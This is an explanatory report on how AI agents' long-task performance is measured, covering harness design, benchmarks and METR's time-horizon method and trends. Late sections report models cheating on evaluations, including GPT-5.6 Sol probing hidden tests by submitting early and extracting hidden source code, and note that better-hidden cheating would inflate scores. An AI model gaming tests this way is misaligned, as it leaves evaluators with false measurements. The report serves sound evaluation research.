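# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on long tasks, and separating gains in the model from gains in the harness

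## What is an AI agent, and what does its score on a long task measure?

An AI agent is a computer system that works towards a goal by acting, observing the result, and choosing its next action based on what it observes. The idea is older than language models, but most agents now under study are built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text. The model itself only produces text, so it needs other software to carry out the actions it writes, such as editing a file or pressing a button, and to feed the results back to it. Engineers call this software a harness, or sometimes a scaffold. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent built on a language model as a model paired with a harness. The AI developer Anthropic uses the same definition in its guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

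Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for deciding whether an agent has completed each one. The usual score is the percentage of tasks completed. That score depends on much besides the model, as following one run shows. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from start to scoring.

### One run from start to finish

Most software relies on libraries, code that other people maintain, and a new version of a library can break the programs that use it. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 203 real cases of this into a benchmark called DepBench. One comes from js-wacz, a JavaScript tool for packaging web archives. The tool used version 8.1.0 of glob, a library that lists the files whose names match a pattern, and an automated update program proposed moving to version 10.3.3. The newer version offers its functions under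 different names, so js-wacz had to import a function named `globSync` instead of calling `glob.sync`. The human repair changed two lines in the main source file.

The agent starts with the project as it stood before the upgrade and an instruction to perform the upgrade. It has 60 minutes and works inside a container, an isolated software environment that is identical for every agent. It may download packages and read the library's documentation, but the test software blocks the project's web pages, where the human repair is public.

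*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. On the glob task, the loop would run roughly as follows. The harness first builds the prompt, the text that the model will read. It contains general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, the permissions in force, the current folder and, last, the task. The model then outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, which is structured text that names the tool and its inputs. Here it would probably first request a search of the project for uses of glob. The harness runs the search, adds the request and the results to the end of the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. Codex resends the accumulated history each time it calls the model, so the model can use only what the harness has kept in the prompt from earlier in the run.

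The loop then repeats. The agent might change the version number, install the new glob, run the project's tests, read the error, open the documentation, edit the import and run the tests again. The prompt grows with every pass. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) in one call. This limit, called the context window, covers both the prompt and the model's output.

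A harness therefore eventually has to shorten the history. Codex replaces it with a smaller set of items once the token count passes a threshold. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shortens it in two stages. It replaces bulky old tool outputs with short stubs when the history reaches 60% of the usable window. If the history still exceeds 85%, a separate call to the same model summarises the oldest part. The task description and at least the two most recent passes stay word for word. When Fan and colleagues switched this function off, any run that outgrew the window ended with an error. The glob repair is small and might never reach the limit, though a few long test logs could push it over.

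A run normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool request, which the harness treats as a sign that the work is over. A run can also end because time runs out. Fan and colleagues' harness also stops a run after 300 steps, or after eight identical failing tool calls in a row.

DepBench scores the files the agent leaves behind and ignores its final message. After the run, a scoring program adds tests that the agent never saw, then installs, builds and tests the project. A run that hit the time limit still passes if its files pass. Anthropic makes the same distinction for a booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

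Hidden tests are useful only if they detect the right thing, so Luo and colleagues required four versions of the project to give the results below before they added a task to the benchmark.

| Version of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original project | Pass |
| New library version and hidden tests, without the human repair | Fail |
| New library version and hidden tests, with the human repair | Pass |
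| Human repair and hidden tests, with the old library version | Fail |

The second row shows that the upgrade breaks something, and the fourth means an agent can't pass by skipping the upgrade. But a pass-or-fail score is still coarse. In another DepBench task, an upgrade changed some ID numbers from one integer type to another. Two agents converted the outer layer of the code but left a helper function that turned the numbers back into the old type. Both runs counted as failures, though a reviewer might call the work mostly done.

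### Five things behind the score

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists five influences on an agent's score: the model, the harness, the environment, the budget and the evaluator, which this report calls the scorer. A change to any of them could turn a pass on the glob task into a failure.

The model makes the choices, such as which file to open and what to write in it. But Zhu and colleagues point out that identical model weights can produce different outputs on different serving software, and that a small difference early in a run can change everything after it. A provider's content filter may also reject a request before the model generates anything, and a benchmark that checks only the end result will still record a failure.

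The harness determines what the model reads and which of its requests take effect. One harness may repair and execute a badly formed tool request that another would reject.

The task comes with an environment, which includes files, installed programs, network access and outside services. Fan and colleagues gave their agents no web search because many of their tasks came from public bug reports, and a search could have found the published fix. An environment can also change while the agent stays the same. For example, an agent that searches the live web may find different pages next month.

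The budget is the set of limits on a run's time, steps, tokens or money. A run that hits a limit before the work is finished usually fails, and the score does not show whether ten more minutes would have been enough. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, caps both tokens and time, and afterwards checks whether the model had enough tokens.

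Scorers also make mistakes. Anthropic reports that an audit of the benchmark Terminal-Bench identified a risk in tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, when the tests check only one location. A competent agent can fail such a task by choosing another folder. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, argue that the result then reflects guesswork about the scorer's assumptions. In another test, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy that gave the simulated customer a better result than the expected solution, but the scorer marked the run as failed.

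Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same harness under the same conditions, the gap is evidence of how the models compare in that harness, though it could be due to chance. If each developer built and tuned a separate harness, the gap compares two complete systems, and the lower-scoring system may contain the better model. Zhu and colleagues compare this with motor racing, where a lap time depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy, so a faster lap alone does not show that the engine is better.

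### What "long" means

Researchers measure the length of a task in at least four ways: how long a skilled person would need, how many steps the agent takes, how many tokens it processes, and how long it runs. The same task can be long by one measure and short by another.

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster than the person, partly because it takes fewer actions and looks up less. Human time is also the basis of the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. Human time is useful for comparing agents because a task's length stays the same when the model or the harness changes.

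The number of steps an agent takes on the same task can vary between runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the number of steps a task requires from the number a run actually takes, since repeated failures can stretch a twenty-step task to eighty. The harness also affects the count. When Fan and colleagues gave models a small context window and no means of shortening the history, the median run on one benchmark lasted 20 to 30 steps, depending on the model. With shortening switched on, the median run on the same tasks lasted roughly 50 to 180. Sources also define "turn" differently. Bolin uses it for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls, while Fan and colleagues use it for a single pass through the loop.

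Token counts and clock time are also imperfect measures of a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites Vending-Bench, a business simulation whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although the individual decisions are simple, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours. Clock time depends heavily on how fast a provider serves the model, which is one reason METR does not report it. A long task does not always need a long context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats window size as a property of the model and the system serving it, and length as a property of the task. A harness that keeps discarding old material can fit a task of many steps into a small window, but it may discard something the agent needs later.

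Whether a task is long probably depends on how its steps are connected, not on how many there are. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* similarly defines a long task as one whose outcome depends on keeping track of information, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. Its main example is a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes, in which the only two that changed the outside world, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, mattered more than the other 96.

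### Capability and reliability

Whether an agent can ever complete a task is a question of capability. Whether it completes the task dependably is a question of reliability. An average score mixes the two, as a pair of imaginary agents with ten tasks each shows:

- Agent A passes the same five tasks on every run and never passes the other five.
- Agent B passes each of the ten tasks on half of its runs.

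Agents A and B both average 50% on the ten tasks. B can complete all ten, but not reliably, while A can complete only five but does so every time. A user who needs a task done on the first attempt can therefore rely on A for five tasks and on B for none. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails just as often but at random.

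Only repeated runs of the same task can tell A from B. Luo and colleagues ran each agent once per task in their main comparison, which is enough to estimate an average but not to tell A from B. METR makes six runs per task. One pass is poor evidence about the next run, but if the agent did the task as intended, it does show that the agent can do the task under those conditions. El Filali and Bedar's claim that a single correct output "proves nothing" therefore seems too strong.

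Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" more broadly, to also cover whether an agent copes with small changes in its conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do.

### Benchmarks that recur

Five benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on these questions.

- **SWE-bench Verified** consists of 500 real problem reports from popular Python projects, and an agent passes by changing the code so that the failing tests succeed and the others still do.
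- **Terminal-Bench** sets command-line jobs such as building the Linux operating system's core from source, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of each task as a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution.
- **tau-bench** puts an agent in a customer-service role, for example at a shop or an airline, while a second model plays the customer.
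- **GAIA** asks general-assistant questions that have short, checkable answers but may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.
- **CORE-Bench** asks an agent to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data, and then to answer questions about the output.

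## How is task length turned into a measure of what an agent can do?

A benchmark score is the percentage of tasks an agent completes in one particular set, so it is hard to compare with scores on other sets or on the easier benchmarks of several years earlier. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed a single scale for agents of very different ability. They ordered tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, then used a fitted curve to find the length at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. This length is the agent's time horizon.

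Kwa and most of the co-authors worked at METR, which has used the method ever since. The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many aptitude tests, which uses one set of right and wrong answers to estimate both how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Kwa and colleagues made one change, which was to fix each task's difficulty in advance based on how long it takes humans, so that an agent's ability is measured in minutes and hours.

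### Timing people

The method needs tasks that a person can do from written instructions, without knowing some larger project, and that a program can score. The original collection ran from a few seconds of human time to about 30 hours. These are some of its tasks:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
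| 9 minutes | Find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip |

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of experience and get the same instructions and tools as the agents. For the main set of longer tasks, METR recorded the professionals' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. A task typically gets about four human attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

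The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan in the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the team didn't want people who take far longer than others to dominate the estimate. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) estimated that switching to ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

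METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This discards a lot of data. In the 2025 study, people succeeded in 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. Still, if a competent engineer gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Rein accepted this, but thought that using the information would require more people per task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28–47%. A two-hour horizon would become roughly two and a half to three hours for the same agent.

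Task length also depends on who is timed, and METR times skilled contractors who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some problems from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish it in a few minutes.

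Filan raised a more basic worry about measuring difficulty by the times of people who succeed. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes perhaps a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for people who know how, but far fewer do. Human time rates the two tasks as equally difficult. Rein replied that this was partly intended. Models could already answer exam questions that most people can't while failing at ordinary errands, and the team wanted a scale that reflected the number of actions a task needs more than the rarity of the expertise. He called this speculative. The scale therefore deliberately leaves out how rare the expertise is, and tasks with the same human time can still differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

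### Fitting the success curve

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have graded scores, such as the error of a model the agent trains. For these, they set the pass mark at roughly human performance, so a run that gets most of the way to that mark still counts as a failure.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. Across all the models in the 2025 study, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. The method depends on this relationship, which may not hold for every kind of work. METR cites OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, where the price of a job did not correlate with a model's success. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and METR does not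 explain the lack of correlation in its note.

For each agent, METR fits a curve of this form, here in the notation of Nguyen and Fithian:

**log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂(t)**

- **t** is the human time of a task, in minutes in the example below. Its base-2 logarithm counts doublings from one minute: 0 for a one-minute task, 3 for an eight-minute task and about 7 for a two-hour task.
- **p** is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of that length, and p / (1 − p) is the same chance expressed as odds. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is a natural logarithm, so these become 0 and 1.386.
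- **a** is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task.
- **b** is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. A larger b means a steeper curve.

The formula assumes that every doubling of task length reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Logistic regression then finds the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Because an agent that passes one crossword task will probably pass a similar one, METR groups related tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of four tasks counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

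At a 50% success rate, the left side of the formula is zero, so b log₂(t) equals a and the 50% horizon is t = 2^(a/b). Any other horizon is a fixed number of doublings away from the 50% horizon. For the 80% horizon, that number is 1.386/b.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, makes a convenient example. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a METR figure that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. The ratio of 137 to 25 is 5.48, or 2.45 doublings. The log-odds change by 1.386 over that distance, so b is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.56, and a comes to about 4.0. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40%. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives:

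| Predicted success rate | Doublings below the 50% horizon | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 2.5 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 3.9 | about 9 minutes |
| 95% | 5.2 | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | 8.1 | about half a minute |

The curve also falls gradually past the 50% horizon. GPT-5's estimated chance of completing an eight-hour task is still about one in four.

METR's estimates supply only the 50% and 80% rows, and the same a and b determine both, so they are not separate measurements. METR points out that if an agent improves only on the long tasks that it passes a fifth of the time, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, which can lower the agent's 80% horizon.

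### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

Half a minute at 99% is what the formula gives, and there are several reasons not to treat it as a fact about GPT-5.

One obstacle to measuring a 99% horizon is the number of tasks required. An agent with a true success rate of 99% will fail about three tasks in 300, and a smaller set would produce too few failures to estimate the failure rate with any confidence. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which is more than its entire current suite contains. The tasks need to be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the kinds of task the agent fails in practice.

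Broken tasks would also distort estimates much more at this level. If a faulty scorer makes 2% of tasks impossible, even a perfect agent passes only 98% of the full set, so every model would have an estimated 99% horizon of zero. The same 2% would barely change an estimate of the 50% horizon.

The tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says such tasks are harder to design and harder to time people on reliably.

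The shape of the curve is also a problem. It predicts almost certain success on the easiest tasks, but METR (2026) observes in a March note on its modelling assumptions that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Nguyen and Fithian also find that tasks barely get harder for AI systems between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the 80%, 90% and 95% rows for GPT-5 all fall in that range.

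METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends. That may well be right about the pace of improvement, but the length of the horizons at those higher rates is still unknown. Someone whose task is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more needs to know that length, and METR acknowledges that such tasks exist.

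### The Time Horizon 1.1 suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on. The tasks come from three sources, which differ in how human times are obtained.

| Source | Tasks | Kind of task | Where the human time comes from |
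|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) | 66 | Single steps lasting seconds, such as guessing which file holds a password | METR staff, timed by a web application until they choose an answer |
| HCAST | 157 | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, from about a minute upwards | Successful attempts by contractors, or estimates |
| RE-Bench | 5 | Open-ended machine-learning research | Fixed at eight hours; the pass mark is the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours |

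When too few people completed a task, or nobody tried it, an expert estimates how long it would take. Nguyen and Fithian put the share of such tasks at 29%. They are concentrated among the longest tasks, where current agents most need testing. METR measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Both measured and estimated times are rough. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but this isn't possible with a single expert estimate.

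METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers do not train models on them, deliberately or by accident. The five RE-Bench tasks, 28 HCAST tasks and one SWAA task are public.

The new suite changed the estimates for old models, even though the models were the same. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The worked curve above uses the 138-minute estimate. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, and a small part to a new system for running the tests. A horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it, so figures from different versions of the suite are not directly comparable.

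By May 2026 the best models were near the limit of what Time Horizon 1.1 could measure, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November and reported new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others far longer than those in the original suite.

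### How METR tests a model

METR starts with elicitation, which means finding a set-up that lets the model use its abilities. On a small development set of tasks, its researchers choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a misunderstanding about the format of a tool request. The harness may be a simple one like ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, or a developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex. The researchers move to the larger test set only after making these fixes. If they adjusted the harness on the test tasks, they could fit it to those tasks and overstate what the agent can do elsewhere.

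METR publishes time horizons under the names of models, but two models on the same chart may have run in different harnesses. Using different harnesses is defensible if the aim is to show each model near its best, but the chart then compares agents, meaning models together with their harnesses.

At the current six runs per task, a full test requires roughly a thousand runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but testing takes at least one to two weeks because the testing system breaks down or tasks need repair, and some runs have to start again.

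Part of that time is spent looking for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the agent may have satisfied the scorer without doing the task, and staff also search by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the final scores. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours under this rule. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above the range METR considers reliable. In some of those runs the agent submitted work early to find out what the hidden tests were, and in one it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

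The standard rule is reasonable because a user gains nothing from an agent that finds the test instead of doing the task. But the rule probably understates ability in some cases. An agent that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, and the run does not show whether it could have.

### Common misreadings

METR's January note describes the time horizon of AI agents as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace with a 50% success rate." The most common mistake is to read it as how long an agent can work unattended. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task in much less than two hours, or run for much longer on one it never completes.

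Task length counts only work that must be done in sequence, so a thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks. METR treats a search for a few facts in ten million words the same way, because many copies of a model could each read a portion. An agent that reads all the text has shown that it can keep working for a long time, but this doesn't increase its time horizon.

An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a day's work in any job. The contractors were unfamiliar with the code, so eight hours of their time may be an hour or two for an experienced employee. Horizons also depend on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to areas such as self-driving and computer use. For computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research,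 partly because the models perceived images poorly. METR also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Most jobs are also less tidy than the tasks in the suite. Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task had about three of the 16, and none had more than eight. The researchers judged that writing a good research paper would involve nine to 15. Among tasks of equal length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the average success rate by roughly eight percentage points.

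A two-hour horizon doesn't make it safe to give an agent every task shorter than two hours. On GPT-5's curve, the agent still fails a fifth of the time at 25 minutes, and these averages hide large differences between tasks of the same length. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate. METR suggests that an agent that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

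Even with better statistics, horizons of months or years would be hard to interpret. Every task in the suite is self-contained and none involves interacting with another person, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the employee's whole job alone. METR says its tasks give no basis for choosing between these meanings.

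## How fast has the time horizon grown, and how far can the trend be trusted?

METR's measurements show that the time horizons of leading AI models have grown roughly exponentially with release date, doubling in about the same number of months each time. To estimate this doubling time, researchers plot the horizons on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, then fit a line to the points and calculate the doubling time from its slope.

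In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR's January 2026 revision put the doubling time at 4.3 months for models released since 2023. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, gives a figure of about 3.6 months for METR's update of 20 November 2026.

The table below shows some of METR's estimates on the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The other figures date from January 2026, before a small correction described below.

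| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | about 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | about 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

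### Why the doubling time keeps changing

Seven months, then 4.3, then 3.6 looks like steady acceleration. But the figures cover different periods and rest on different sets of tasks, and both affect the result. In January 2026 METR calculated the doubling time for three periods on its old and new suites:

| Models included | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
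| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the top row match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the oldest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, instead of retesting them. In the other rows, the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The new suite made the trend line steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of the earlier GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for the later GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly from the old ones in their spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

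The choice of starting year matters even more. On the new suite, it can change the doubling time from 196 days to 89, which raises the growth in horizons from about 3.6-fold to about 17-fold a year. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues were "fairly confident" only that horizons doubled one to four times a year.

The shorter doubling times for later periods suggest that growth sped up after 2023, but it is less clear that it sped up again in 2026. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls within METR's January interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023, so it is compatible with no change. Newsroom America's report on the update mistakenly attributes a four-month doubling time to the original chart, which showed seven months.

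### The November 2026 update

In the title of METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on a task suite that now extends far beyond the old limit of about 30 hours. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

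In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that if the trend continued for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. METR reported week-long horizons 20 months later. This only partly matches the forecast, because Kwa and colleagues had general-purpose agents in mind, and a week-long horizon on METR's tasks is a narrower achievement.

Projecting the long-run trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a similar result. If the best horizon had started at one hour in February 2025 and doubled every 196 days, it would have reached about nine hours by late November 2026, less than a quarter of a 40-hour working week.

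Cotra made her forecast in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, set by Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She allowed for faster growth and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, with Opus 4.6 estimated at 12 hours, she called her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative". The November result is close to the top of her range, although it comes from a different set of tasks. So far, forecasts based on the 2019–2025 rate have underestimated growth.

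### Running out of long tasks

Estimating a 50% horizon requires both tasks an agent usually passes and tasks it often fails. When an agent passes most of the suite, few tasks show where its success rate falls to half, so the estimate depends largely on the fitted curve. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but the human times for all but five of them are estimates.

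The extra tasks reduced the uncertainty for a while. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one. But Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than 12 times the lower limit, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

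METR produces these intervals by bootstrapping, a method that imitates the effect of having chosen a different set of tasks. It draws families of tasks at random from the suite, with some families appearing more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task. It fits the curve again to the resulting sample and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. A very wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite.

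In *How to game the METR plot*, one critic describes this problem in the original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its runs at tasks of one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. The critic suspected that this two-to-four-hour range held only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. If so, a developer could have raised its model's horizon considerably by training it for one type of contest.

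METR found a similar case with Opus 4.6. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, moved most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10% but cut Opus 4.6's from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, the suite's five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 already passed one of them every time. On the other four, its success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

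Training on the public tasks could have produced such a jump, but Anthropic told METR it had not done this, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate, because the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. Still, a handful of similar tasks accounts for nearly five hours of its time horizon.

### The March correction and the shape of the curve

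With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis also have large effects. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software contained a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty added to a fit to stop it from following random variation too closely. The penalty discouraged steep curves, so every agent's curve was slightly too flat. For a strong agent, which passes most of the shorter tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, giving a longer horizon. For a weak agent, it tends to give a shorter one. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the mistake had made growth look slightly faster than it was.

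The correction left a related problem with the logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so it gives the occasional failures there a very low probability. Fitting the curve to those failures raises that probability by flattening the whole curve.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The hypothetical agent is at least as good as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon is nine hours instead of 12. Its 80% horizon is nearly twice as long as the real agent's, at more than two hours.

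Random errors in the human times cause a different distortion, probably inflating the horizons of the strongest models. A task often ranks among the longest partly because its time was overestimated, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by about a third.

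These are METR's estimates for Opus 4.6, using the same runs throughout:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method after the March correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

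METR warns against relying on the adjusted figures, since the true effect of errors in human times could be anything from no reduction to a reduction of about 60%. All five values fall within the published interval, but all are at or below the standard estimate, which suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low. However, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons.

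On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about values above 16 hours. METR publishes a horizon only when it has an estimate it considers reliable. It then had no such estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it cautions that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable models. METR attributes the gaps to limited capacity, but a shortage of long tasks in its suite could also contribute, because the strongest models are the hardest to measure.

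### How much cheating runs can change

By June 2026 the estimate could also depend on how METR scored cheating. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. It calculated the horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
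| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The results differ so much because the rules make different assumptions about whether the model could have completed the task without cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes the model could not have, while counting it as a success assumes it could. Leaving out cheating runs avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that give METR the most information about a strong model. So little evidence remained that the upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

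METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Even the standard rule covers only the cheating that METR detects, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a longer horizon. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

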